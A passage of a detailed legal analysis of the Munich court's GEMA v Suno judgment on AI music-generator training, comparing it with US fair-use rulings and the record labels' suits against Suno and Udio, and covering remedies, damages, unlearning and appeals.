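The court also objected that Suno had not explained why it needed these six songs in particular (paragraph 517). This standard is too high, because a generator trained on millions of recordings would work almost as well without any one of them, so no developer could ever justify copying a particular song. The judge in Kadrey asked a more useful question, whether models in general work better when developers train them on complete, high-quality books. The parties in Munich did not dispute that Suno's training required complete recordings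 (paragraph 12). The third factor should therefore depend on what the outputs revealed, and GEMA's case was much stronger on that point.

### Three kinds of market harm

The judge in Kadrey focused on the fourth factor and described three ways AI training might harm the market for a work. The courts have treated these differently.

| Harm | Example | Bartz | Kadrey | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
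| Replacement | A user plays a generated "Atemlos" instead of the original | Not alleged | Not shown | Found |
| Lost licence fees | Suno trains on "Atemlos" without paying for a training licence | Rejected | Rejected | Not considered |
| Competing music | Listeners switch from "Atemlos" to thousands of new generated Schlager songs | Rejected | Possible, but not proved | Not decided |

GEMA defined the relevant market as music that people play and listen to through downloads, streaming, radio and television. It expressly excluded the market for training licences, so the court ignored Suno's long submissions on that market (paragraph 529). The exclusion also let GEMA avoid a circular argument. A developer owes a licence fee only if its training is not fair use, so the loss of that fee cannot easily show that the training was not fair use.

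Suno argued that nobody had shown that its users play generated versions instead of the originals, and that the public benefit of its generator outweighed any harm. The judges put the burden of proof on Suno, because fair use is a defence (paragraph 524). They noted that free users could obtain substantially similar songs without paying, save them and publish them. The court also had to consider what would happen if the conduct became widespread. The judges thought even rare matches would have a considerable effect, given the generator's popularity.

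Suno's output could plausibly replace the original songs for some uses but not all. Anyone who only wants to hear "Atemlos" can play it on YouTube, which is much easier than entering the same prompt into Suno until the tune appears. The risk is greater when someone wants a cover version to publish or sell. One of the YouTube tutorials that GEMA submitted promised to show viewers how to turn famous songs into cash with Suno.

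The court also cited a post by an investor in Suno, who said she had moved most of her music listening from a streaming service to Suno (paragraph 528). This contradicts Suno's claim that people do not use its generator to listen to music. But she did not say she listened to copies of existing hits, so her post is better evidence that new songs compete with those hits than that copies replace them.

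The result on this factor therefore depends heavily on the burden of proof. Meta also bore that burden in Kadrey, but it produced evidence that its model caused no harm, and the plaintiffs failed to rebut it. According to the Munich court, Suno's only argument against direct replacement was that the outputs were not similar and had taken several prompts to produce (paragraph 526). Data on what its users request and play could have given Suno a stronger defence.

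### US rulings since the Californian cases

In September 2026, two months after the Munich judgment, a US appeals court rejected a fair use defence in another AI training case, Thomson Reuters v ROSS Intelligence. Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw, whose editors write short summaries of the points of law in a judgment, called headnotes. ROSS had used material derived from these headnotes to train a rival search tool.

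In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with their owner. The court therefore upheld the trial judge's February 2025 decision against ROSS.

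The trial judge had found that some factors favoured one party and some the other, as the law firm Klehr's *In a First of Its Kind Ruling a Delaware Federal Court Rejects* explains. The table shows which side each factor favoured. For Bartz and Kadrey, it covers only the training.

| Factor | ROSS, trial court | Bartz and Kadrey | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Rightholder | Developer | Rightholder |
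| Nature of the work | Developer | Rightholder | Rightholder |
| Amount used | Developer | Developer | Rightholder |
| Effect on the market | Rightholder | Developer | Rightholder |

ROSS won the third factor at trial because its users received judicial opinions and never saw a headnote. This supports the Munich judges' emphasis on what reaches the public. The law firm Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) reports that the trial judge rejected the comparison with cases such as Sega because those cases concerned functional computer code and copying necessary to innovate. The Munich court used a similar argument but did not discuss ROSS, although the trial ruling was more than a year old and would have helped GEMA.

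The appeal ruling supports the Munich court's conclusions about purpose and competition. It may go further, because ROSS lost although its tool did not reproduce the headnotes. By the same reasoning, the maker of a generator whose songs compete with those in its training data could lose even if the generator memorised none of them. But ROSS copied one company's product to build a direct rival, while Suno trained a general music generator on millions of recordings.

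Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that ROSS was not a generative AI case, and that lawyers expect parties to test the ruling's reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as a disservice to fair use.

An earlier ruling by the same appeals court helps Suno somewhat. In ASTM v UpCodes, decided in April 2026, the court refused a preliminary injunction against a website that had republished, word for word, technical standards incorporated into building codes. The website used the standards for a different purpose, to tell people what the law is. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, warns that applying the ruling to AI may be harder than developers hope.

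UpCodes shows that verbatim copying can still be transformative, but a generated "Atemlos" has no comparable second purpose. UpCodes helps Suno more on market harm. The law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that the decision depended on the claimant's failure to prove that the website had taken over its market. The Munich judges required less proof from GEMA, though a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction has to show more at that stage than one answering a defence at trial.

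Neither appeal ruling would bind a court in Massachusetts, where Suno is based, because the state is in a different federal circuit. The next major decision may come from New York, where OpenAI has asked for judgment without a trial. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), an article by the technology industry association CCIA, calls the New York cases the "latest and most important opportunity" to resolve the dispute. The record labels' US suits against Suno and its competitor Udio could test the Munich reasoning more directly because they concern music generators.

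### The US test for an injunction

After rejecting fair use, the court had to decide whether to prohibit further copying for training. Under German law, a claimant who proves an infringement and a risk of repetition is normally entitled to an injunction. Under US law, the court has discretion to grant one, applying a four-part test from the Supreme Court's 2006 patent decision in eBay v MercExchange. US courts also use this test in copyright cases.

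Suno said that GEMA had met none of the four requirements, and that a German court lacked the factual basis to apply an American standard of fairness. The judges answered that German law also requires them to weigh fairness in many cases (paragraph 536). They found that GEMA met the test (paragraphs 537 to 545):

| Requirement | The court's reasons |
|---|---|
| Irreparable harm | Suno cannot undo the use of the songs, and GEMA does not know how many other infringing outputs exist |
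| Money is not enough | Damages compensate for the past, but nobody can predict future outputs |
| The balance of hardships favours the claimant | Suno can take a licence, and it obtained the songs by circumventing the cipher |
| No harm to the public interest | Other companies can still offer licensed or non-infringing generators |

GEMA's willingness to license the songs doesn't necessarily show that money would be an adequate remedy because, as the court pointed out, a licence also sets how long, where and how the licensee may use a work. In eBay, the US Supreme Court likewise refused to treat a willingness to license as an automatic bar to an injunction.

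The finding of irreparable harm fits the order less well. The judges referred to the continuing use of Suno's finished models and to their future outputs, but the US part of the order prohibits copying the songs for training. That ban can prevent Suno from training a new model on "Atemlos", but not an existing model from generating the song. The court gave a better reason when it answered Suno's claim that the dispute was moot. A defendant who has stopped an infringement must show that the infringement will not resume, and Suno had not shown this (paragraph 540).

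Suno argued that an injunction would harm the public interest by making useful technology harder to obtain. The judges thought developers could license their training data, and quoted the judge in Kadrey, who had called a similar warning from Meta "nonsense" (paragraph 531). Sag argues that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. His objection matters for a rule covering all training data, but this injunction concerns six songs, whose rightholders Suno could easily identify.

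## What the order requires and what happens on appeal

LG München I ordered Suno to stop the four infringements, to disclose their extent and the revenue from them to GEMA, and to pay damages. The only amount it set was €5,049.70, for the legal fees for GEMA's warning letter. The prohibitions could cost Suno far more, because removing six songs from a trained model is hard.

### What Suno may no longer do

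Without GEMA's consent, Suno may not copy the six songs in the United States to train a music generator, or store them in Germany in a model's parameters. It also may not communicate them to the public in Germany by offering such a model or a generator that uses one. The fourth prohibition covers altered versions like the six outputs in evidence. Its wording doesn't specify a country, but GEMA had made clear that this prohibition was meant to cover acts in Germany (paragraph 138). All four prohibitions also apply if Suno has someone else, such as its outside server provider, carry out the act.

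The order refers to versions 3.5 and 4 because GEMA proved its case for those models. Suno could not avoid the order just by releasing a version with a new number. German courts extend an injunction to acts that are essentially the same as the proven one, and the judges said GEMA should not need a new lawsuit for every altered version (paragraph 142). A later model that still contained "Atemlos" would therefore probably breach the order, though GEMA would have to prove that it contained the song. If the generator produced a different Kristina Bach melody, GEMA would have to sue again.

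For each breach, the court can fine Suno up to €250,000 or order up to six months' detention, which its managers would serve. The €250,000 is a ceiling for future breaches, although PPC Land's headline says that the court "sets 250,000 euro penalty". Suno would have to pay only if GEMA applied for a fine and the court found that Suno had culpably broken the order. The money would go to the state, not to the composers. German courts can also treat closely connected acts as one breach, so a hundred infringing outputs would not necessarily lead to a hundred fines.

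### Information and damages

GEMA obtained information and damages for only four songs, because one co-author of the two Alphaville songs had not signed GEMA's agreement. Suno must list its infringing acts and the revenue from them. For the German acts, the list must go back to 1 July 2023. Suno released its first test version that month. The order sets no start date for the American training copies. SKW Schwarz apply the July date to all the information, but that could have left out some of the copying, since Suno began collecting the songs in the first half of 2023.

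The court declared Suno liable for damages without naming an amount, because GEMA cannot calculate its claim until it has the information. If the two sides cannot agree on an amount, GEMA will have to bring a second suit. Liability for the German acts requires fault, and the court found Suno at least negligent (paragraph 412). The negligence finding is easier to defend than the finding that Suno acted in full knowledge of the consequences. US law does not require fault for damages (paragraph 548).

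Under German law, copyright owners can base damages on their own loss, on the infringer's profit or on the licence fee that reasonable parties would have agreed beforehand. Many choose the licence fee because they then do not have to prove lost sales. But it is unclear what a reasonable fee would be for one song among millions.

An invented example shows how much the method matters. Suppose Suno earned €10 million from German users, a licence for all its training music would have cost 10% of that, and the training set contained two million songs.

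| Way of calculating the fee for the four songs | Result with invented figures |
|---|---|
| An equal share for every song in the training set | €2 |
| A share based on outputs, if 1 in 10,000 contains one of the four songs | €100 |
| A flat fee of €5,000 per song | €20,000 |

GEMA could fairly object to equal shares, because a hit is worth more to a licensee than a forgotten album track. Suno could reply that no developer would agree to the flat fee, which would come to €10 billion for the whole training set. A fee based on outputs avoids both problems, but GEMA can calculate it only if Suno has records of what its generator produced.

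Courts often use a collecting society's published rates as a guide. For unlicensed public performances, the BGH has long let GEMA charge double the normal rate to cover the cost of its inspectors, but it has not made this a general rule for copyright infringement.

US law also offers statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss and can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. GEMA did not claim them (paragraph 539), and they generally require timely registration with the US Copyright Office. The maximum for four songs would be $600,000. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany* (2026), Suno raised over $400 million from investors in June 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion. Damages for these songs alone are therefore unlikely to threaten Suno, but the same method of calculation could matter a great deal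 if GEMA sued over thousands of songs.

### Publication and costs

Once the judgment is final, GEMA has six weeks to publish the order at Suno's expense in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper. The notice will fill a quarter of a page in the business section of a weekend edition. Suno objected that the public already knew enough about the case. The court replied that the ruling mattered to every author whose work a developer had used for training (paragraph 414). Suno must also pay all the costs of the proceedings, although GEMA lost on the making-available claim.

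### Enforcement before the judgment is final

GEMA can enforce each of the four prohibitions before an appeal is decided if it first provides €150,000 as security, or €600,000 for all four. The security for enforcing the order to provide information is €70,000. The court also set security of €10,000 for the newspaper notice, but this has little practical effect because GEMA may publish the notice only after the judgment is final.

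The security protects Suno in case a higher court overturns the judgment. GEMA would then have to compensate Suno for any harm from the enforcement, even if GEMA had acted in good faith. GEMA takes in €1.34 billion a year and can easily provide the €600,000 security, but its liability could be much higher. If Germany accounted for 4% of the $300 million in annual revenue that Suno has claimed, a year's withdrawal from the country would put $12 million in sales at risk. GEMA can limit its risk by enforcing only some of the prohibitions, since each has its own security. Suno can ask the appeal court to suspend enforcement.

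### What Suno would have to change

GEMA did not ask the court to make Suno delete the training files or destroy the models, so this order does not stop Suno from offering versions 3.5 and 4 outside Germany. Inside Germany, Suno has several options, but most satisfy only part of the order.

| Measure | Training copies in the US | Storage in Germany | Offer in Germany | Outputs in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
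| Filtering the outputs | No | No | Perhaps | Yes, if reliable and fast enough |
| Moving the model to servers abroad | No | Yes | No | No |
| Withdrawing the generator and model from Germany | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing the songs from the parameters | No | Yes, if complete | Yes, if complete | Yes, if complete |
| Retraining without the songs and replacing the old model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
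| Taking a licence from GEMA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An output filter would clearly satisfy only the fourth prohibition, and only if it compared melodies and worked fast enough. Users can start listening before a song is finished, so checking the finished recording would be too late. Even if the filter stopped a song, a German server might already have stored part of it, which the court counts as reproduction. Suno could respond that the order forbids it to reproduce *and* communicate altered versions, whereas GEMA had asked for a ban on either. Suno would be safer generating and checking each song outside Germany and sending users only those that pass.

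It is less clear whether a filter would also satisfy the third prohibition. If users could no longer obtain the songs with simple prompts, Suno could argue that offering the model no longer communicated them to the public. The judges accepted that a copy can exist without being publicly accessible (paragraph 278). But this argument would fail if the filter let some attempts through.

Suno may already have complied with the second prohibition by moving its model. In its brief of 7 April 2026, Suno said that it no longer kept any parameters on German servers. The court disregarded this because Suno had raised it too late (paragraph 312). Moving the model would not have defeated the injunction anyway, because German courts presume that an infringer may repeat an infringement. To rebut that presumption, Suno would have had to promise not to repeat the infringement and agree to pay a penalty if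 it did.

A licence from GEMA would be the simplest solution, because the order applies only to what Suno does without GEMA's consent. But GEMA can license only the compositions, so Suno would still need permission from the record labels to copy their recordings.

### Removing a song from a model

Retraining is the most reliable way to remove a memorised song. Suno would take the six songs out of its training data and train a new model from random parameters. It would have to remove every version of the songs, not only the six YouTube recordings, because GEMA's rights are in the compositions. If fifty cover versions of "Forever Young" stayed in the training set, the new model could memorise the melody from those, and copying them for training would also breach the first prohibition.

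A search by title would miss mislabelled recordings, so Suno would also have to search by melody. The similarity measure in *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* could help, but that study used written music, so Suno would first have to transcribe its recordings.

Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative. The developer keeps the trained model and adjusts its parameters until it stops producing certain material. One method reverses the usual training step, making the next token of "Atemlos" less probable instead of more probable, while the developer continues ordinary training on other music to preserve the model's abilities. This is difficult because the same parameters contribute to many songs. If the adjustment is too small, users may still retrieve the melody, but if it is too large, the model may get worse at Schlager in general.

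It is also difficult to show that unlearning has worked. If n independent recordings contain no match, the true rate of matches is, with 95% confidence, below about

3 / n.

If Suno repeated GEMA's 176 prompts for "Atemlos" after unlearning and found no match in the 352 recordings, the true match rate could still be as high as 0.85%. Suno would need about 30,000 recordings without a match to show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, and this would cover only one prompt. A proper test would also have to include sound-alike nonsense lyrics like those in *Bob's Confetti*.

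Suno has access to the model's parameters, so it could also calculate the probability the model assigns to the melody, much as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does for text. But the court did not say how low that probability must be before the model no longer contains the melody. Under the ruling, a model can contain a song even if ordinary users cannot retrieve it, so unlearning that only hides "Atemlos" from them would not satisfy the ban on storing it in Germany.

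### Suno's response and the appeal

On the day of the ruling, Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it disagreed with the judgment and was considering its options, including an appeal. It said the court had mischaracterised how its technology works, how people use it and how US law applies. These complaints relate to the disputes over memorisation, GEMA's prompts and fair use, respectively.

An appeal would go to the Higher Regional Court of Munich, which is already handling OpenAI's appeal. The losing side has one month to appeal after it receives the full judgment. Reed Smith and SKW Schwarz published their notes on the ruling before that month ended, so the notes don't cover whether Suno appealed or whether GEMA enforced the order. GEMA could also appeal on the making-available claim, but it has little reason to, because the ban on communication to the public gives it much the same protection.

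The appeal judges have to accept the first court's findings of fact unless they see specific reasons to doubt them. Suno could cite GEMA's selection of outputs and the court's refusal to appoint an expert as such reasons. If the appeal judges were persuaded, they could appoint an expert themselves. This is probably Suno's best chance of changing the result, because much of the judgment depends on the finding of memorisation.

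Suno also asked the Munich court to refer questions of EU law to the CJEU. The judges refused, partly because they thought the CJEU's existing rulings gave enough guidance on reproduction (paragraph 557). They had discretion to refuse, but they overstated how clear the law is, since none of the rulings they cited dealt with a model's parameters. If the case reached the BGH and depended on an unclear point of EU law, the BGH would have to refer that point to the CJEU.

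The US claim would probably not reach the BGH. That court checks whether lower courts took proper steps to establish foreign law, but it generally does not review how they interpreted it. The Higher Regional Court could therefore make the final decision in Germany on whether Suno's training was fair use.

### Enforcement in the United States

Suno has to take the German prohibitions seriously if it wants to keep its German customers. The ban on copying in the United States is harder to enforce, because German authorities cannot act there. US state laws on foreign judgments mostly cover sums of money, not injunctions. An American judge could still recognise the ban out of comity, but that would mean barring an American company, on a German court's authority, from doing something in America that American law may allow. GEMA would probably do better to sue in the United States, where it should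 expect a new dispute over fair use.

Once a German court has set an amount, a damages judgment is more likely than a fine to be enforceable in Massachusetts. Like most states, Massachusetts has a statute for recognising foreign money judgments, but it excludes fines. Fines may be easier to collect in other EU countries. In Realchemie v Bayer (2011), the CJEU held that the EU rules on enforcing judgments also cover a German fine for breaching a patent injunction. Any assets Suno has elsewhere in the EU could therefore be at risk.

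Suno could also argue that enforcing a German award of damages would violate American public policy. In Sarl Louis Feraud v Viewfinder (2007), French fashion houses tried to enforce a French judgment in New York against a company that had published photographs of their shows online. The US appeals court told the trial judge to examine whether fair use would have protected the photographs, because fair use helps protect free speech. Suno's argument would be stronger against damages for training than against damages for the German outputs, because a generated song that follows the melody of "Forever Young" almost note for note is unlikely to be fair use.

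## How the US record-label suits against Suno and Udio differ

Suno was already defending its training in a US court when GEMA sued it in Munich. In June 2024, labels belonging to the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts. They also sued Udio, a competing music generator from Uncharted Labs, in New York. The labels object to the same kind of copying as GEMA did in its US claim, but they own recordings, not compositions, so they have a weaker claim over what the generators produce.

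### What Suno and Udio admitted

The labels asked both courts to declare that the companies had used their recordings without permission and to forbid further use. They also sought $150,000 for each recording, according to the law firm Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*.

Suno had called the contents of its training data confidential, so the labels at first inferred the copying from outputs, much as GEMA later inferred memorisation. They entered the lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode" with a description of its style, and reported 29 outputs that resembled Chuck Berry's recording. UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the current version of the claim against Suno, still includes these tests.

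The tests became less important in August 2024, when both companies largely conceded the copying. Suno (2024) admitted in its first answer that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably" included some of the labels'. Udio's *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to Complaint* (2024) contains a similar admission. Law360's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* reports that the RIAA, the labels' trade association, called this "a major concession". The main dispute since then has been whether the copying was fair use.

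Suno said in the same answer that it had collected music from the open internet while respecting paywalls and passwords. In May 2025 it told the labels that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with free programs such as YT-DLP. That September, the labels asked the court to let them add a claim for circumventing YouTube's rolling cipher, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*.

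Suno and Udio both replied that the cipher controls copying, not access, the argument that failed in Munich. Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the claim against Udio proceed in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports. Judge F. Dennis Saylor let the claim against Suno proceed on 18 August. Saylor wants evidence on how the programs work before deciding whether Suno broke the law. He wrote that the programs might reach the files by authorised means.

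In Munich, Suno did not dispute that it had circumvented the cipher, and argued that the circumvention proved the cipher ineffective. The labels could try to hold Suno to that statement in Massachusetts.

The labels also argue that fair use does not excuse circumvention. If the court agrees, Suno could win on fair use for training and still owe damages for the downloads. GEMA made no separate circumvention claim.

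### Settlements and second suits

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license recordings for a new subscription service, as Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025) reports. Warner settled in November and also granted a licence. Udio then made deals with Merlin, which licenses music for independent labels, and with the publisher Kobalt. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* describes Sony as the only major company still suing Udio.

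Warner also settled with Suno in November 2025. The two companies agreed on a licensing partnership, and Suno bought Warner's concert-listing service Songkick, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media*. Universal and Sony continued their suit.

The labels also tried to add 61,026 recordings to the 560 already in the Suno case. They had identified these with Audible Magic, a service that recognises recordings by their acoustic fingerprint. Judge Saylor refused because the additions would delay a decision on fair use, but he noted that the labels could file a separate suit. They did so on 18 September 2026 over 60,202 recordings, according to *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), a report by PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases. Sony had done the same in New York, where it filed a second suit against Udio in July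 after failing to expand the first.

The second suit against Suno also covers its newer v6 models. Suno says it developed v6 in partnership with the music industry (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*). The labels argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno's licence from one major company has not stopped the other two from suing over its new models.

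A fair use ruling in the labels' first case against Suno is unlikely before the second half of 2027, and any trial would come later. As of October 2025, the deadline for motions to decide the case without a trial was 19 June 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants extension in UMG v. Suno* (2025). After several extensions, it is now 22 June 2027, as PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports. Suno wants the second case to wait for the fair use ruling in the first.

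### Why the labels do not sue over the outputs

American law gives the owner of a recording a narrower right than it gives a composer. Under section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, a label can stop others from duplicating the "actual sounds fixed in the recording", but not from making a new recording entirely of independently recorded sounds, even if they closely imitate the original. This is why Taylor Swift could re-record her old albums even though someone else owned the first recordings.

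Congress adopted this limit in 1971, when it first gave recordings federal copyright protection. Suno points out that the record industry wanted the limit. Labels needed a remedy against people who copied and sold their records, but they did not want lawsuits over new records that only sounded like old ones.

Suppose a Suno user obtains a track with the melody of "Forever Young", sung by a new voice over newly generated synthesisers. The melody is the work of Alphaville's songwriters, so the track infringes the right in the composition. The label that owns Alphaville's recording has no copyright claim over the track, because none of its sounds come from that recording. Small changes to the example alter the result under US law:

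| Act or output | Right in the composition | Right in Alphaville's recording |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the recording for training | Infringement, unless it is fair use | Infringement, unless it is fair use |
| Same melody, new voice and instruments | Infringement | No infringement |
| Same melody, close imitation of the singer's voice | Infringement | No infringement, though the singer may have a separate claim over his voice |
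| New melody with a piece of the original trumpet recording | Infringement only if the piece contains enough of the composition | Infringement, unless the piece is too short to matter or its use is fair |
| New melody in the same synth-pop style | No infringement | No infringement |

The labels therefore concentrate on the training copies, and state in their complaint that they do not currently allege that Suno's outputs infringe their rights. GEMA could sue over both the training copies and the outputs because a composition remains the same work when someone else performs it.

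The labels say they may still extend their claims to outputs if the evidence shows that these recapture parts of their recordings. Their best examples are producer tags, the short signature sounds some producers put in their tracks. One Suno output began with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, although the prompt did not mention that name.

Suno could reply that its generator made new sounds that only imitate the tag. The labels could answer with the Munich court's comparison to MP3 files. If the parameters contain a compressed version of the tag, the generator arguably plays back the original sounds at lower quality. But the labels would have to prove that the model had memorised the sound itself, which is harder than proving that it had memorised a tune.

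The labels' existing tests are poor evidence of this because they mostly show similar melodies. Suno answered that hundreds of recordings of "Johnny B. Goode" exist, so a matching melody does not prove that it trained on Universal's version. It added that the melody belongs to the composition, which other companies own. GEMA had neither problem, since any recording of "Atemlos" contains Kristina Bach's music. Suno's admission about its training data makes the objection less important to the labels' main claim, but it would matter again if they sued over outputs.

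### Fair use without infringing outputs

Suno argues that the labels' case will fail because they did not challenge the outputs. In its view, copying is fair use if the public never sees the copies and the finished product does not infringe. This defence is stronger in Massachusetts than it was in Munich, where the judges rejected fair use largely because the outputs contained the songs.

The labels have to rely more on economic harm. They argue that generated music could flood the market, a theory the Munich court did not need to rule on. They also claim lost fees for AI training licences, which GEMA expressly excluded from its case. The recent settlements help the labels show that AI companies will pay for such licences, but they do not remove the circularity GEMA avoided, since those fees are lost only if training requires a licence. The appeal ruling against ROSS is more useful to the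 labels because it did not depend on infringing outputs.

A smaller suit may produce the direct evidence of market harm that the authors who sued Meta lacked. Poseidon Wave Media, the company behind the independent duo The American Dollar, sued Suno in May 2026, claiming that it lost nearly all its licensing revenue because of Suno. Poseidon would still have to show that Suno, rather than some other market change, caused its losses.

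### What discovery can add

Parties to a US lawsuit can demand data, documents and sworn answers from each other before trial. The labels cite Suno's sworn answers as the source for their claim that it used YT-DLP. Suno has also said that it preserved its training data and that the labels will be able to search it.

Such evidence could directly show much of what GEMA had to infer. The training data would show how many recordings and covers of "Forever Young" Suno used, which affects how likely the model was to memorise the song. Records of prompts and outputs could show how often users receive a known melody. An expert with access to the parameters could run the memorisation tests that the Munich court decided the case without. Internal messages might show whether Suno knew it was circumventing a protection measure.

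The labels may not obtain all of this. The two sides have argued over the scope of discovery, and after a hearing in March the magistrate judge issued *Order Regarding Discovery Disputes* (Levenson, 2026), which separated the issues he could decide from those still under discussion. The labels also have less reason than GEMA to look for memorised melodies, because their claim over the training copies does not depend on memorisation.

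Discovery can help defendants too. According to the law firm McKool Smith, the plaintiffs in another US AI case had to disclose how many attempts they needed for each positive result. A similar order against GEMA would have shown how many of its 176 prompts for "Atemlos" produced the song. The main text of the labels' complaint also omits the number of failed attempts for "Johnny B. Goode", though it gives the number of matches.

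### What statutory damages change

Unlike GEMA, the labels are claiming statutory damages. These normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. Suno (2026) argues in its September answer to the first suit that any infringement was innocent, which would allow the court to award as little as $200 per work.

| Award per recording | First suit: 560 recordings | Second suit: 60,202 recordings |
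|---|---|---|
| $200, innocent infringement | $112,000 | $12 million |
| $750, ordinary minimum | $420,000 | $45 million |
| $150,000, maximum for wilful infringement | $84 million | $9 billion |

The range of possible damages is so wide that Suno's state of mind could matter more than any calculation of lost sales. Suno will have difficulty defending its claim of innocence for recordings it knew belonged to record companies. The labels say their YouTube pages identified the copyright owner and displayed the ℗ symbol. Suno can answer that it honestly believed its training was fair use, but that is a better argument against wilfulness than for innocence.

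The labels also want up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If Suno circumvented the cipher once for each recording in the second suit, that would add as much as $150 million.

These figures give Suno a strong reason to settle before trial. The maximum award in the second suit is well above investors' $5.4 billion valuation of the company in June 2026, though a court could award far less. The Munich judgment puts much less pressure on Suno because it covers six songs and leaves the damages to be calculated later.

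| | GEMA v Suno | Universal and Sony v Suno | Sony v Udio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Munich | Massachusetts | New York |
| Right | Compositions | Sound recordings | Sound recordings |
| Acts attacked | Training copies, storage in the model, offer of the model, outputs | Training copies, circumvention | Training copies, circumvention |
| Main defences | No memorisation; users' responsibility; text and data mining exception; fair use | Fair use; misuse of copyright to limit competition; no right to sue over circumvention | Fair use; the cipher does not control access |
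| Internal evidence | No US-style discovery; GEMA relied on outputs and Suno's own statements | Discovery, including training data | Discovery, including training data |
| Remedy | Injunction, information, damages not yet calculated | Labels seek an injunction and statutory damages | Sony seeks statutory damages, possibly over $4.5 billion in the second suit |
| Status | GEMA won at first instance | Two suits; fair use motions due in June 2027 in the first | Second suit filed in July 2026; Sony the only major label without a deal |

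Music Connection's *Sony Sues Udio Again* gives the possible damages in the second Udio case.

### Suits by songwriters and publishers

American collecting societies such as ASCAP license public performances, not copying for AI training, so publishers and songwriters have to bring claims like GEMA's themselves.

The closest American counterpart to GEMA's suit is the one that Eight Mile Style, which publishes songs by Eminem, filed against Suno in California in November 2026. It alleges that the generator copied Eminem's lyrics in its outputs (Loupia, 2026, *Suno fait l’objet de deux nouvelles plaintes pour des imitations présumées*). Much will depend on whether the prompts already contained those lyrics, a difficulty GEMA avoided by suing only over the music. Later that month, Eight Mile Style added 108 songs to the case, which is worth $47.7 million (Klein, 2026, *Eight Mile Style Adds 108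 Tracks to Suno Suit, Calls Denials 'False'*).

The country musician Tony Justice has brought a proposed class action for independent artists, who often own both their recordings and their compositions. Suno objected that the plaintiffs had not plausibly identified outputs substantially similar to their songs. MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 Judge Saylor still let the federal copyright and circumvention claims proceed, but dismissed claims under a Tennessee consumer protection law. He has not yet decided whether any output infringes, but the case could lead an American court to answer that question, which the labels have avoided.

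Other independent artists take the opposite approach. In Loevy's *Woulard v Suno Complaint* (2025), they sue over recordings, compositions and lyrics but say their claims do not depend on matching outputs. They therefore do not need to show memorisation, but they also give up the evidence that helped GEMA most against the fair use defence.

Some plaintiffs have turned to the law on voices and identity, because section 114(b) allows imitation of a recording. Elvis Presley's rights holders rely on Tennessee's ELVIS Act (So, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*). A group led by the musician Jason Isbell claims that Suno exploits artists' names and identifying features (Complete Music Update, 2026). Suno may respond that a state cannot prohibit imitation that Congress deliberately allowed. The plaintiffs can answer that they are protecting a person's identity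 rather than a label's recording.

### The Munich ruling in the American cases

Neither the labels' amended complaint of 25 August 2026 nor Suno's answer of 1 September mentions the Munich ruling. The omission from the complaint is not very revealing, because the labels seem to have written much of the text earlier. They still value Suno at about $500 million, less than a tenth of the valuation investors agreed to in June.

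The ruling does not bind American judges, and GEMA's win concerned compositions, so it does not prove the labels' claims over recordings. The ruling could still help the labels contest Suno's fair-use defence. Suno defends its training as a step towards "an ultimately non-infringing new product", but the Munich judges found that six of its outputs infringed copyright even by the American test. The labels could cite that finding, although it concerns composers' rights. Suno would probably reply that GEMA's prompts were unrepresentative, and discovery in the American case could show how often ordinary users receive such songs.

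## GEMA's lawsuits and licences as one strategy

GEMA wants Suno to buy a licence, not to stop generating music, and it presented licence terms four months before it sued. The court order increases the pressure on Suno to accept a licence, and the judges used the possibility of a licence to show that the order was reasonable.

### Why permission comes before price

A collecting society can charge for a use only if the law reserves that use to the author. A concert promoter pays GEMA because playing a song in public requires the author's consent. GEMA cannot charge people for singing the song in private, because that requires no consent. Before the Munich rulings, it was unclear whether training a model, storing a song in its parameters or generating a similar song required consent. LG München I has now held that all three required consent in the case of six songs.

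GEMA also tries to make more AI training require its consent by excluding its repertoire from the text and data mining exception. On its *Text and data mining* page, GEMA declares this reservation of rights and requires licensees, such as broadcasters and online services, to add a machine-readable reservation when they put its music online. If these reservations are valid, developers that would otherwise rely on the exception need a licence even for a model that memorises nothing. The Munich court did not decide whether they are valid.

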